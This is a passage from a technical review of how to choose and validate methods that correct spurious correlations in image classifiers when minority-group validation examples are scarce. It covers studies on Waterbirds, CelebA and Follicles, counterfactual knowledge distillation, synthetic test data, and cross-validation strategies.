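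Prior knowledge would not have identified the best position either. Delzer and Bender expected it to be early in the network for a simple spurious feature and late for a complex one. Gender is arguably the most complex feature in their datasets, yet the three latest positions gave the lowest test AGA on asymmetric CelebA Blond. On the symmetric version, layer 4 was best, and layer 1, which had helped a little on the asymmetric version, made the model clearly worse.

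On Follicles, the P-ClArC model with the highest validation AGA used a linear classifier to find the vector and had a test AGA of 76.6%. Using the pattern vector, with every other setting unchanged, would have given 81.1%. This 4.5-point difference is the study's clearest measure of the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong model, but it is uncertain because the Follicles test set is as small as the validation set. If the smallest test group has 24 images, each image moves AGA by about one point, so four or five images could account for the whole difference.

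On Squares, where the features are simple, two validation images per minority group were enough for the search to find the best position. Validation and test AGA both peaked at layer 1 in the symmetric and asymmetric versions. Validation AGA still overestimated test AGA, as it did on the other datasets.

For RR-ClArC, where settings other than the layer also matter a great deal, Delzer and Bender compared the 20 configurations with the highest validation AGA:

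- On symmetric Squares, test AGA broadly followed validation AGA. The top three configurations had exactly the same validation score, so Delzer and Bender reported the mean of their test results.
- On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the configuration with the highest validation AGA also did well on the test set.
- On Follicles, configurations with similar validation scores had noticeably different test AGAs, and some were worse than the uncorrected network. The configuration that scored highest on validation nevertheless did best on the test set as well, and the top three were better on average than the rest.

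All of these results used true group labels. With labels inferred by an algorithm, the relationship on Follicles disappeared.

Comparing only the top 20 configurations probably understates how useful validation was. The search had already discarded the configurations with low validation scores, and many of those may have been poor on the test set too. The true differences among the remaining 20 are likely to be smaller, so noise accounts for more of the ranking. A comparison over the whole grid would show how well validation AGA separates good configurations from bad ones, which is a different task from finding the best of the good ones.

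Delzer and Bender also did not test a larger validation set while keeping the search the same. They attribute the wrong choices to the shortage of minority images, which is very plausible given the sampling error with only two images. But they used one validation set for each dataset version, so their results cannot show how often a different pair of images would have led to a better choice.

### Did a small search make Group DRO steadier?

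Group DRO improved AGA on all nine dataset versions, and Delzer and Bender describe its results as much more consistent than RR-ClArC's. They think this is probably because Group DRO had few settings to tune. That explanation is sound in principle, because trying fewer settings leaves fewer chances for a model that relies on the spurious feature to score well by luck.

Delzer and Bender's own results only partly support this. P-ClArC also had an extensive grid search, and it improved both AGA and WGA on all nine versions. Group DRO lowered WGA on symmetric CelebA Smiling from 7.3% to 4.8%. DFR had the smallest search, yet they describe its effectiveness as more variable than Group DRO's. The separate reason they give is that, in most cases, the network already correctly classified all 32 images used for DFR's retraining, which left little error to learn from.

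The number of settings also leaves out checkpoints. Group DRO usually ran for several hundred epochs and sometimes for more than a thousand, and Delzer and Bender calculated validation AGA after each one. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but the search was still larger than five values of one penalty.

RR-ClArC was also very sensitive to its settings. Small changes sometimes drastically changed both validation and test AGA, and good settings for one dataset could fail on another. A wrong choice therefore lowers test AGA more with RR-ClArC than with a method whose configurations all perform similarly, even if both searches have the same number of configurations. To separate the effect of this sensitivity from that of search size, one could rerun the RR-ClArC selection on random subsets of five configurations. If search size is the main problem, the gap between validation and test results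 should shrink.

### Just Train Twice with a twentieth of the validation set

Liu and colleagues tested directly how few group labels Just Train Twice needs for tuning. They reduced the validation sets of Waterbirds and CelebA to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their original size, chose the hyperparameters by WGA on what remained, and measured WGA on the test set. The table adds the number of examples to expect in the smallest minority group if all groups shrank in proportion:

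| Validation set | Waterbirds: images | Waterbirds on land | Test WGA | CelebA: images | Blond men | Test WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | 19,867 | 182 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 239 | 27 | 84.0% | 3,973 | 36 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 119 | 13 | 86.9% | 1,986 | 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 59 | 7 | 76.0% | 993 | 9 | 82.2% |

The caption to Liu and colleagues' results appears to name the wrong dataset. According to the caption, performance drops on CelebA at one twentieth of the full validation set, but the figures show the drop on Waterbirds. The main text matches the figures, since it gives low validation sizes of 119 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA at which worst-group accuracy remained high.

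On Waterbirds, the result is better with one tenth of the validation set than with one fifth. A smaller validation set cannot be more informative on average, so at least some of the variation is chance, and the drop to 76.0% may partly be chance too. Liu and colleagues report a single result for each size.

On CelebA, the test WGA is identical for the three larger validation sets, which suggests that the search chose the same model each time. At one twentieth, it evidently chose a different one. The test set has 180 blond men, so the increase from 81.1% to 82.2% amounts to two more photographs classified correctly and is not a sign that the smaller validation set worked better.

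Two features of the search probably made it easier to choose well with few examples. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight penalty, taken from earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained the first model for *T* epochs, trying values of 40, 50 and 60 on Waterbirds and 1 and 2 on CelebA. If they tried three values for the number of repetitions, as they did on the text datasets, the search had 27 configurations on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. With up to 300 epochs per run, the Waterbirds search could still produce about 8,000 checkpoints to choose from.

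The search also covered only good values of *T*. In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied *T* from 20 to 100 and found that WGA was high between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. All three values in the grid fall in that range, so the reduced validation sets were never needed to rule out a *T* of 20 or 100. A developer with a new dataset and only seven minority examples would not start with such a well-chosen grid.

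The remaining candidates still differed a great deal, as the gap on Waterbirds between tuning for average accuracy (62.5% test WGA) and tuning for WGA (86.7%) shows. Suppose that these are two models' true accuracies on waterbirds on land, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that a small validation set ranks them correctly is then:

| Waterbirds on land | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead |
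|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 7 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| 13 | 89% | 6% | 4% |

Thirteen images are usually enough to detect a 24-point difference, but two are not. These figures are too optimistic for a full search, which has many more candidates, but they suggest why the tenth-size set could work well despite a standard error of around ten points for a single model. Good results only required avoiding the bad models, not finding the best one.

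### Selecting with 1% of the annotations

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) ran a more extreme test in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. Their method, SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), starts with an ordinary trained network and a checkpoint from earlier in its training. In its best-performing form, SELF collects the held-out examples on which the two models disagree, obtains their class labels, and finetunes only the last layer on them. These examples include a higher share of minority examples than the held-out data as a whole. SELF uses half of the validation set for this step and the other half, with group labels, to choose hyperparameters. Over three runs, its mean test WGA was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

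LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF is robust even with 1% of the group annotations used for model selection. If this means 1% of the selection half, with every group shrinking in proportion, the numbers are tiny:

| Dataset | Annotated examples | Expected in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 99 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 412 | 3 |
| CivilComments | 226 | 11 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a sample of six annotated images will often contain none from the smallest group, and the selection score then cannot reflect that group's accuracy. SELF's robustness is therefore poor evidence that six images are enough to measure WGA. More likely, the SELF configurations in the search all performed similarly, so even a nearly random choice among them did little harm.

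That explanation is plausible because SELF changes only the last layer of a network that has already learned useful features. LaBonte and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which uses fixed settings to retrain the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. It reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, almost the same as SELF, but only 73.7% on CelebA. Even if small selection sets are harmless for SELF, this does not carry over to a method like RR-ClArC, whose results can change drastically with its settings.

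### Experiments on smaller reference and calibration sets

Two more recent experiments also reduce the amount of validation data, but they vary the part that the correction method learns from. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, which uses a group-annotated validation set both to build a reference set and to select the model. Cutting the Waterbirds reference set from 599 examples to about 60 lowered test WGA only from 90.9% to 89.8%. WGA fell further, to 82.5%, in a test where 30% of the reference set's class labels were wrong.

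This shows that POTER can learn from a small reference set. It may not show that a small set is also enough for selection, because the description of the experiment mentions only the reference set, and the selection data may have stayed at full size.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a similar test on Waterbirds, which used different portions of the validation set to calibrate the model. Larger and more diverse calibration sets gave better group robustness. This experiment, too, varied the data that the method uses to correct the model.

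A dataset can be large enough to learn from but too small for choosing between models, because noise affects the two uses differently. A method that learns from 60 examples combines information from all of them, and it starts from a network already trained on thousands of others. Selection compares the scores of many finished models, so the search tends to keep a model whose score is inflated by noise.

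### Why the results differ

The two main experiments differ in almost everything that could affect selection:

| | Delzer and Bender | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest validation group | 2 images (about 12 to 24 on Follicles) | 7 to 133 on Waterbirds, 9 to 182 on CelebA |
| Smallest training group | 8 images (93 on Follicles) | 56 on Waterbirds, 1,387 on CelebA |
| Configurations | Up to 156 for P-ClArC, more for RR-ClArC | Perhaps 27 on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA |
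| Network before training | ResNet-18 with random weights | ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet |
| Selection score | AGA | WGA |

The number of minority examples is the most obvious explanation, and the only one that either study tested by changing the validation set. The Waterbirds results fit it, since WGA stayed high with 13 waterbirds on land and fell with seven. But WGA did not fall on CelebA with nine blond men, and on Follicles the link between validation and test results was fragile even with at least 12 images in the smallest group. None of these experiments tried the sizes between two and seven on the same dataset. They do not support a general rule that ten examples, for instance, are enough.

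The total size of a validation set can be misleading because sets differ in how balanced they are. The Waterbirds set splits each class evenly between land and water, so even its 59-image version should contain about seven waterbirds on land and 23 landbirds on water. These minority images make up about half the set. Delzer and Bender's validation sets have 200 images but only two or four from minority groups. Balance cannot be essential, though, because the CelebA set is heavily skewed and its smallest version still led to a good model. Balance probably matters mainly because it raises the number of minority examples.

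It may even have a drawback for WGA. At one twentieth of its full size, the Waterbirds validation set has about seven waterbirds on water and seven on land, and having two such small groups tends to push the measured WGA down. On CelebA, blond men are the only group this small, since about 144 blond women remain. This could be one reason results suffered on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, though no experiment has tested it.

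The size of the search is also an untested explanation. The searches for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC probably had more configurations than the one for Just Train Twice, but the methods differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary only the number of configurations and keep the method and validation images the same.

Delzer and Bender attribute the difference between their datasets to the difficulty of the features. Two images may represent a group well when only the brightness of a square and its background varies, but two photographs cannot represent all blond men. Their results provide some evidence for this, because Squares and CelebA Blond had the same number of minority images and the same selection procedure, yet P-ClArC's selection worked on Squares and chose the wrong layer on asymmetric CelebA Blond.

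However, the two datasets also differ in how much P-ClArC improved test AGA. The gain was 27.5 points on symmetric Squares but only 1.7 points on symmetric CelebA Blond, where test AGA was similar at most layers. When configurations are this close, noise can easily reverse their order even if the images represent the group perfectly, though a wrong choice then does little harm. Separating the two explanations would require datasets with equally large differences in test AGA between configurations but features of different complexity.

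Starting from a pretrained network may help too. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can recognise many shapes and textures before it is trained on waterbird images. Delzer and Bender's networks were trained from scratch on 800 images, only 8 of them in each minority group. Pretraining could make more of the candidate models acceptable, so a poor choice would matter less. This is conjecture, since neither study compared pretrained and untrained networks on the same small validation set. The larger minority groups in Liu and colleagues' training data could have had the same effect.

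All these comparisons are less certain because they were not repeated with new draws. A developer who draws seven waterbirds on land may get seven typical ones or seven unusual ones, and cannot tell from a single draw which is more common. In Cawley and Talbot's experiment, the choice varied widely from one small validation set to the next.

Repeating the selection would take little compute because it requires no further training. A researcher could save each candidate model's predictions on the full validation set, draw thousands of small subsets, choose a model on each one, and look up its test WGA. The full CelebA validation set has enough blond men to try this with subsets containing 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 of them. This would give a distribution of test WGAs for each size, including how often the search picks a bad model, whereas Liu and colleagues' experiment gives one number.

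## Obtaining examples of a group that is missing from validation

Suppose a validation set of 1,000 images contains no waterbirds on land. Model E classifies the bird correctly whatever the background. Model F predicts "waterbird" only if the image shows both a waterbird and water.

| Group | Validation images | Model E's answer | Model F's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | Landbird (right) | Landbird (right) |
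| Landbirds on water | 40 | Landbird (right) | Landbird (right) |
| Waterbirds on water | 260 | Waterbird (right) | Waterbird (right) |
| Waterbirds on land | 0 | Waterbird (right) | Landbird (wrong) |

Both models classify every validation image correctly, so any score calculated from their predicted labels on these 1,000 images is the same for both, even though Model E's true WGA is 100% and Model F's is zero. Adding another million images of the three groups already present would not change this.

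Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a general version of this point. When synthetic data leave part of the real distribution uncovered, a flexible enough family of models contains one that is almost as good as possible on the synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the uncovered part. No criterion computed from the synthetic data can rule that model out, even with unlimited data. The same reasoning applies to a validation set that is missing a group. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a model, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

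An empty group is easy to overlook because evaluation code can still return a normal-looking number. The accuracy in an empty group is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A program that calculates accuracy for each group label it finds and then takes the minimum omits the missing group without warning, and would report a WGA of 100% for Model F. Code that replaces the undefined value with zero gives every model a WGA of zero, so the models can't be ranked. A safer program starts from a fixed list of the groups that should exist and stops if any of them has no validation images.

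### What random collection costs

If a group makes up 1% of all images, a random sample of *n* images contains none of it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 200 images, that is about 13%. A 95% chance of finding at least one example requires 299 images.

Collecting *m* examples of a group with prevalence *q* takes *m*/*q* images on average, so 100 examples at 1% prevalence take about 10,000 images. For a 95% chance of reaching 100 examples, a developer needs about 11,700.

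| Share of all images | Chance that 200 images contain none | Images needed for 100 examples, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 13% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 100,000 |

A paired comparison of two models that disagree on 10% of examples takes about 310 examples from the group to tell 80% accuracy from 85%. At 1% prevalence, finding that many would take about 31,000 images.

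### Looking for the group deliberately

Targeted collection means seeking out new examples of the group, for example by photographing geese in fields. The effort required then depends on how hard each example is to obtain rather than on how rare the group is in a random sample. The validation set will contain a higher proportion of waterbirds on land than the real world does, but this does not distort WGA or AGA, which use accuracies within groups. However, the new examples may be unusual for their group, as when a hundred photographs of geese in one park are used to estimate accuracy on a group that also includes ducks on beaches.

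In targeted annotation, annotators search images the developer already has. Existing labels can narrow the search. In the Waterbirds training data, waterbirds on land are 1.2% of all images but 5% of the waterbirds. If the class labels are known, an annotator can check the backgrounds of waterbirds only, and will find 100 on land in about 2,000 images. The sample remains representative because every waterbird on land has the same chance of selection. Hospital records, camera locations and dates can narrow a search in the same way, provided that the group members found are no easier or harder to classify than the rest of the group.

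Another way to find candidates is to check a model's errors. In the Waterbirds experiment with Just Train Twice, the first model's errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and an annotator could have found them by checking about 260 images instead of 4,795. But examples found this way give a biased estimate of accuracy.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 images with class labels includes 100 from the missing group. A first model gets 60 of these right, along with 98% of the other images, so it makes 40 errors in the group and 198 elsewhere. An annotator who checks only the 238 errors finds 40 members of the group. The first model's accuracy on these 40 is zero, although its accuracy on the whole group is 60%. A second model that is also right on 60% of the group, but makes unrelated mistakes, will get about 24 of the 40 right. The two models are equally accurate on the group but score 60 points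 apart on the images found, so the search favors configurations that make different mistakes from the first model.

Reweighting can correct this if every member of the group had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Each example is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the annotator also checks a random tenth of the 9,762 images that the first model got right, and finds six more members of the group. Each of these six gets a weight of 10, and each of the 40 errors gets a weight of 1. The first model's estimated accuracy on the group is then (40 × 0 + 6 × 10)/(40 + 60), or 60%, which is correct.

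The repair reduces precision because a few heavily weighted images dominate the result. A common measure of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100²/(40 × 1² + 6 × 10²), or about 16. The annotator checked 1,214 images to obtain this sample, and checking that many at random would have found about 12 members of the group. In this example, the search by errors is therefore only slightly better than random annotation once its bias is corrected.

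If the annotator checks only the first model's errors, reweighting cannot correct the sample, because the images that the model got right could not have been selected. Odunlami and colleagues point out the same limit for reweighting between distributions in general. Reweighting also fails if nobody recorded the selection probabilities, for example when someone browses until they find enough examples. Such examples can still be useful for training.

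### Generating the missing images

When real examples are out of reach, a generative model may be able to produce substitutes. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a method that does this without group labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) starts with a trained classifier and looks for changes to an image that alter the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender carried it out as follows:

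1. They trained a generator on the same biased images as the classifier. It was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images.
2. For each training and validation image, they used the generator to make small changes until the classifier switched to the other class. The result is a counterfactual. The generator keeps it realistic, since otherwise the search could end with barely visible noise that fools the classifier but reveals nothing about the features it uses.
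3. A teacher judged whether the true class had changed. If it had, the counterfactual was "true". If the image still belonged to its original class, the counterfactual was "false", because something irrelevant had changed the classifier's answer.
4. They added the false counterfactuals to the data with their original class labels and discarded the true ones.
5. They retrained the last layer of the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

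With Model F, this can fill an empty group. The generator can start from a waterbird on water and change Model F's prediction to "landbird" by replacing the water with land. The teacher still labels the bird a waterbird, so the new image is added to the data as a waterbird on land. To change Model E's prediction, the generator would have to change the bird itself.

The method therefore gets around the argument about empty groups by bringing in new information. It tests the classifier on images outside the validation set, and the teacher knows the right answers. This also gives CFKD its selection score, feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

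feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

All the validation images contribute to this score, including those from majority groups. If the true rate is 80%, using one counterfactual from each of 200 images gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 28 for accuracy measured on two minority images.

But feedback accuracy is an average, so it can hide a failure in one group. In the 1,000-image example, Model F predicts "waterbird" only for images of waterbirds, so all 740 landbirds lead to true counterfactuals. If the generator changes only the background of the 260 waterbirds, Model F has a feedback accuracy of 74% and a true WGA of zero. Reporting the score separately for each starting class would show 100% for landbirds and 0% for waterbirds.

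Direct evidence for feedback accuracy comes mainly from two experiments in the 2023 paper. In the first, Bender and colleagues shifted the brightness of CelebA portraits to match hair colour in every training and validation image, so the minority groups were empty. As they applied CFKD, feedback accuracy moved with accuracy on balanced test images, while ordinary validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. In the second, on images of colorectal cancer tissue, feedback accuracy and test accuracy peaked at the same point. Each experiment followed successive stages of a single correction, so neither tested whether selecting by feedback accuracy finds the best of many configurations.

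Using it for a large search would also be laborious, because each candidate model needs its own counterfactuals. Scoring the 156 combinations in a full P-ClArC grid with one counterfactual per validation image would require 31,200 judgements. The 2023 paper includes a quicker procedure, in which an expert reviews clusters of similar changes together. On the brightness task, this gave results similar to judging each image. A newer version of CFKD, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), uses a faster generator.

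### How well CFKD worked

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, with two validation images in most minority groups, CFKD had the highest test AGA on six of the nine dataset versions:

| Dataset | AGA before | AGA with CFKD | Best AGA of the other four methods | WGA before | WGA with CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 12.0% | 78.0% |
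| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 40.6% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 9.2% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 42.1% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 48.1% | 66.7% |

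The teacher in these experiments was an oracle, a second neural network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with groups of equal size. It stood in for a human expert, on the assumption that an expert could classify minority images accurately. CFKD therefore needed no group labels, but it benefited from a model that had learned from plenty of minority examples. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a developer with such data would not need CFKD, because the developer could train the classifier on it directly.

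There is much less evidence from human teachers. On the follicle images, the 2023 team judged 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the cell layers that define the class instead of the follicle's size, but the team had no unbiased test set to measure the improvement. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, found that a human teacher improved a Squares model, though less than an oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the model to chance, so the gains came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from extra images. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which applies CFKD to rare classes, also used oracles.

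The 2025 and 2026 papers do not independently confirm each other, because they share two authors and report the same five CFKD results for the symmetric datasets and Follicles. The 2025 paper adds a test with empty minority groups, in which CFKD remained effective on Squares and CelebA Smiling.

These results also provide little evidence about how well feedback accuracy works as a selection score. Delzer and Bender used it only to choose among up to 20 epochs of retraining and took most other settings from earlier work. CFKD may have done well because it added useful training images and left few choices to make. Scoring the same candidates by feedback accuracy and by validation AGA would help show whether the selection score also contributed.

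Delzer and Bender suspected that poor counterfactuals caused the failure on asymmetric Camelyon17, but the images looked plausible and they could not find the fault. Without expertise in tissue images, it is hard to say what a correct change from healthy to cancerous tissue should look like, and other specialised fields may pose the same problem. The choice of generator also matters. In 2025, Bender and colleagues replaced the generator's search procedure with three older ones on symmetric Camelyon17, and none improved on the 55.3% reached without correction.

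### Do generated images predict accuracy on real ones?

A developer can also generate synthetic examples of a missing group and measure the model's accuracy on them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) argued for synthetic test data because real test sets give the least accurate estimates for the smallest groups. In the most relevant recent test, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues adapted an image generator to produce chest CT slices for a requested sex, age band and COVID-19 status (*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, 2026). They then evaluated a COVID-19 classifier, trained five times from different random seeds, on ten subgroups defined by sex and age.

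They compared a synthetic test set and a small real one (16,761 slices from 187 patients) against a reference set of 71,037 real slices from 746 patients. The synthetic set was the same size as the reference. The ten subgroups ranked in the same order on the synthetic set as on the reference, both by recall (the share of COVID-19 slices that the classifier detected) and by a measure that combines all types of error. In the subgroups with the fewest real images, estimates from the synthetic set were several times closer to the reference than those from the small real set. In well-sampled subgroups, the small real set was more accurate.

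This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem a developer faces. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on 62,829 slices, about 72% of the pool from which they drew both real test sets. The training data therefore included much of the data used to check the generator, and was far larger than the small test set. The generator also had weak control over age. A separate classifier assigned the requested age band to only 33% to 37% of the synthetic slices, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five bands. Finally, the experiment ranked subgroups for one type of classifier, whereas model selection requires ranking classifiers within a subgroup.

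Odunlami and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether synthetic images can be used to rank classifiers. They used four image generators to make 32,200 synthetic counterparts of real ImageNet photographs. Across varied, ordinarily trained networks, errors on synthetic and real images were positively correlated. But they also constructed a classifier with an error rate of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. They built it to show the worst case, so it does not indicate how often a normal search would find such a model. The risk of such a mismatch may be higher for methods like CFKD, which train on generated images and could learn quirks of the generator that also appear in the images used for scoring.

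Simpler synthetic changes show a similar correlation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between mean class accuracy on artificially degraded images and on images from real adverse conditions. A correlation of that size is useful for discarding bad models, but relying on it could still lead to the wrong choice among the best ones. The study did not involve generative models or rare groups.

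One partial check on a generator is to produce images of groups that are well represented in the real data and see whether a model's accuracy is the same on the generated images as on real images of those groups. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) makes this kind of agreement a goal for synthetic patient records. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the generator, but a match is weaker evidence in its favor, because a generator can reproduce the common groups well and still get the missing one wrong.

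Even a few real examples are therefore valuable for checking a model chosen on generated images. Suppose a developer settles on one model, then obtains ten representative images of the missing group and requires the model to classify at least eight correctly. The model would pass 93% of the time if its true accuracy on that group were 90%, and about 0.2% of the time if it were 30%.

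## Dividing scarce minority examples between training and validation

A minority example can be used to train or test a model, but it is a poor test of a model that has already fitted it. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained an ordinary network on 70% of the Waterbirds training images. The network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in that 70%, but only 8 of the 18 in the remaining 30%. A developer with thousands of minority examples can easily set some aside for validation, but one with ten has to decide whether to use each for training or validation.

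### Three ways to divide ten examples

Suppose a developer has plenty of majority images but only ten landbirds on water and ten waterbirds on land. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model with 90% true accuracy on one minority group scores higher on that group than a model with 60%, if the two make their mistakes independently.

| Division | Training examples per group | Scored examples per group | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Trainings per configuration | Better model ahead |
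|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/2 split | 8 | 2 | 28 points | 1 | 55% |
| 5/5 split | 5 | 5 | 18 points | 1 | 79% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 8 at a time | 10 | 13 points | 5 | 92% |

Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets use the 8/2 split. An even split gives a better measurement, but each model then learns from five minority examples instead of eight. The 79% figure is based on the assumption that training on fewer examples harms neither model, so it makes the even split look better than it is.

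Five-fold cross-validation stratified by group avoids most of this conflict. The developer divides each group into five parts, so every fold contains two landbirds on water and two waterbirds on land. For each configuration, the developer trains five models, each on four of the folds, and scores each model on the remaining fold. Every example counts once in the score, and every model still trains on eight examples per minority group. The standard error of 13 points is approximate because the five models share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent.

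Five-fold cross-validation requires five trainings per configuration, so a developer with enough compute for 50 trainings can try ten configurations instead of 50. The smaller search partly offsets this loss because fewer weak configurations can score well by luck. Two folds would require only two trainings per configuration, but each model would learn from five examples per group.

Stratification matters because a random division can leave a fold with no examples of a group. Assigning each of the ten waterbirds on land to one of five folds at random leaves at least one fold with none about 48% of the time.

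To calculate WGA, the developer should first add up each group's correct answers across the folds, then calculate each group's accuracy from its ten examples, and only then take the minimum. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% in both minority groups and higher elsewhere. The expected WGA is about 73% this way, but about 67% if the developer calculates WGA in each fold and averages the five results, because the minimum of two accuracies is biased further downwards when each is calculated from only two images. AGA is the same either way if each group is split equally across the folds.

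### Cross-validation scores a recipe

The combined score of the five models measures the configuration and training procedure that produced them, rather than any one of the models. After choosing a configuration and procedure, the developer normally uses them to train a final model on all the data, including all ten examples of each minority group. This model has slightly more training data than each of the previous five, but no minority examples remain to test it.

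A single model can also turn out worse than its recipe's average by chance. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, three runs of the same recipe with different random seeds had a mean worst-group accuracy of 63.3% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A developer who can't accept that risk could keep the five models and average their predictions, but would have to run all five networks for each prediction.

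The final run has no validation examples for early stopping, so the developer needs another way to choose its length. The developer can save the five models' predictions after every epoch and pool them to get one score per epoch based on all ten examples. The final run then trains for the number of epochs that gave the best pooled score. Each of its epochs covers a quarter more images than an epoch within a fold, so the same number of epochs means a quarter more updates. Matching either the number of epochs or the number of updates is reasonable, provided that the developer decides which before seeing the results.

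Letting each fold stop at its own best epoch would be a mistake because it would inflate the combined accuracy. Suppose a recipe's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 60% throughout training, and its checkpoints are equivalent to ten independent attempts. The chance that a fold has at least one checkpoint that classifies both of its waterbirds on land correctly is about 99%, so the combined accuracy would nearly always be close to 100%. If all folds stop at the same epoch, the chance that any epoch gets all ten images right is about 6%.

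The folds must also keep related images together. Suppose ten minority X-rays come from five patients, with two images each. Randomly dividing them into folds of two separates about 89% of these pairs on average. Most held-out images would then show a patient whose other image was in the training data, and a model could do well by remembering the patient. Assigning whole patients to folds prevents this, as does keeping all the frames of one scene together when the images come from a wildlife camera. If the ten X-rays come from only two patients, no more than two folds can then contain the group. Even with patients kept together, ten related images carry less information than ten independent ones.

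### Held-out examples for the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting needs some held-out examples to retrain the network's last layer and others to choose the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues use half of the validation set for each purpose, then refit on all of it. In LaBonte and colleagues' version for CelebA, the half used for retraining contributes 92 images from each group. With ten examples per minority group, the same plan would use five to retrain the layer, five to choose the penalty and all ten for the final refit. As with cross-validation, no minority examples would be left to test the final result.

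Delzer and Bender had too few minority images to divide between training and validation, and in most cases their network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly. On symmetric Squares and both versions of CelebA Blond, retraining raised test AGA by one point or less.

This happens because, under the usual training loss for a two-class model, each example changes the last layer's weights in proportion to its features times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. The difference is 0.01 for an image whose correct class gets a probability of 99%, and 0.8 for one whose correct class gets only 20%, so with the same features the second image changes the weights 80 times as much. Once the network fits every image confidently, the weights barely change.

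Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly. They retrained the last layer with Group DRO, once on data the network had already trained on and once on a separate 30% of the training set that it had not seen:

| Test WGA | Ordinary network | Retrained on seen data | Retrained on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.8% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| CelebA | 44.4% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 67.9% | 77.9% |
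| CivilComments | 63.2% | 67.6% | 68.6% |

Retraining on unseen data gave better results on all four datasets, although the difference on CivilComments is small. Seen data still helped a good deal on CelebA, probably because the network had not fitted those examples. In a related CelebA experiment, an ordinary network correctly classified only 46.3% of the blond men in its own training data, which left many errors to learn from. LaBonte and colleagues, who balanced only the classes and used no group labels, found that retraining on seen data changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points on every dataset.

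Cross-validation also takes less compute with last-layer retraining. If the network has never trained on the ten examples, the developer can run every image through it once, store the features that reach the last layer, and cross-validate only that layer. Each configuration then requires fitting five linear classifiers instead of training five networks.

But the network would then train without any minority examples, so the background would predict the class perfectly in the training data. LaBonte and colleagues expect their own last-layer methods to do worse when the correlation is complete. A network pretrained on a broad collection of images may still have useful features for birds, but none of these experiments tested that with the minority groups removed.

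### Spending every group label on retraining

Nguyen and colleagues' method, classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS), works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network without group labels and keep the checkpoint with the best average accuracy on the validation set.
2. Retrain only the last layer with Group DRO, on examples with group labels that the network has not seen.

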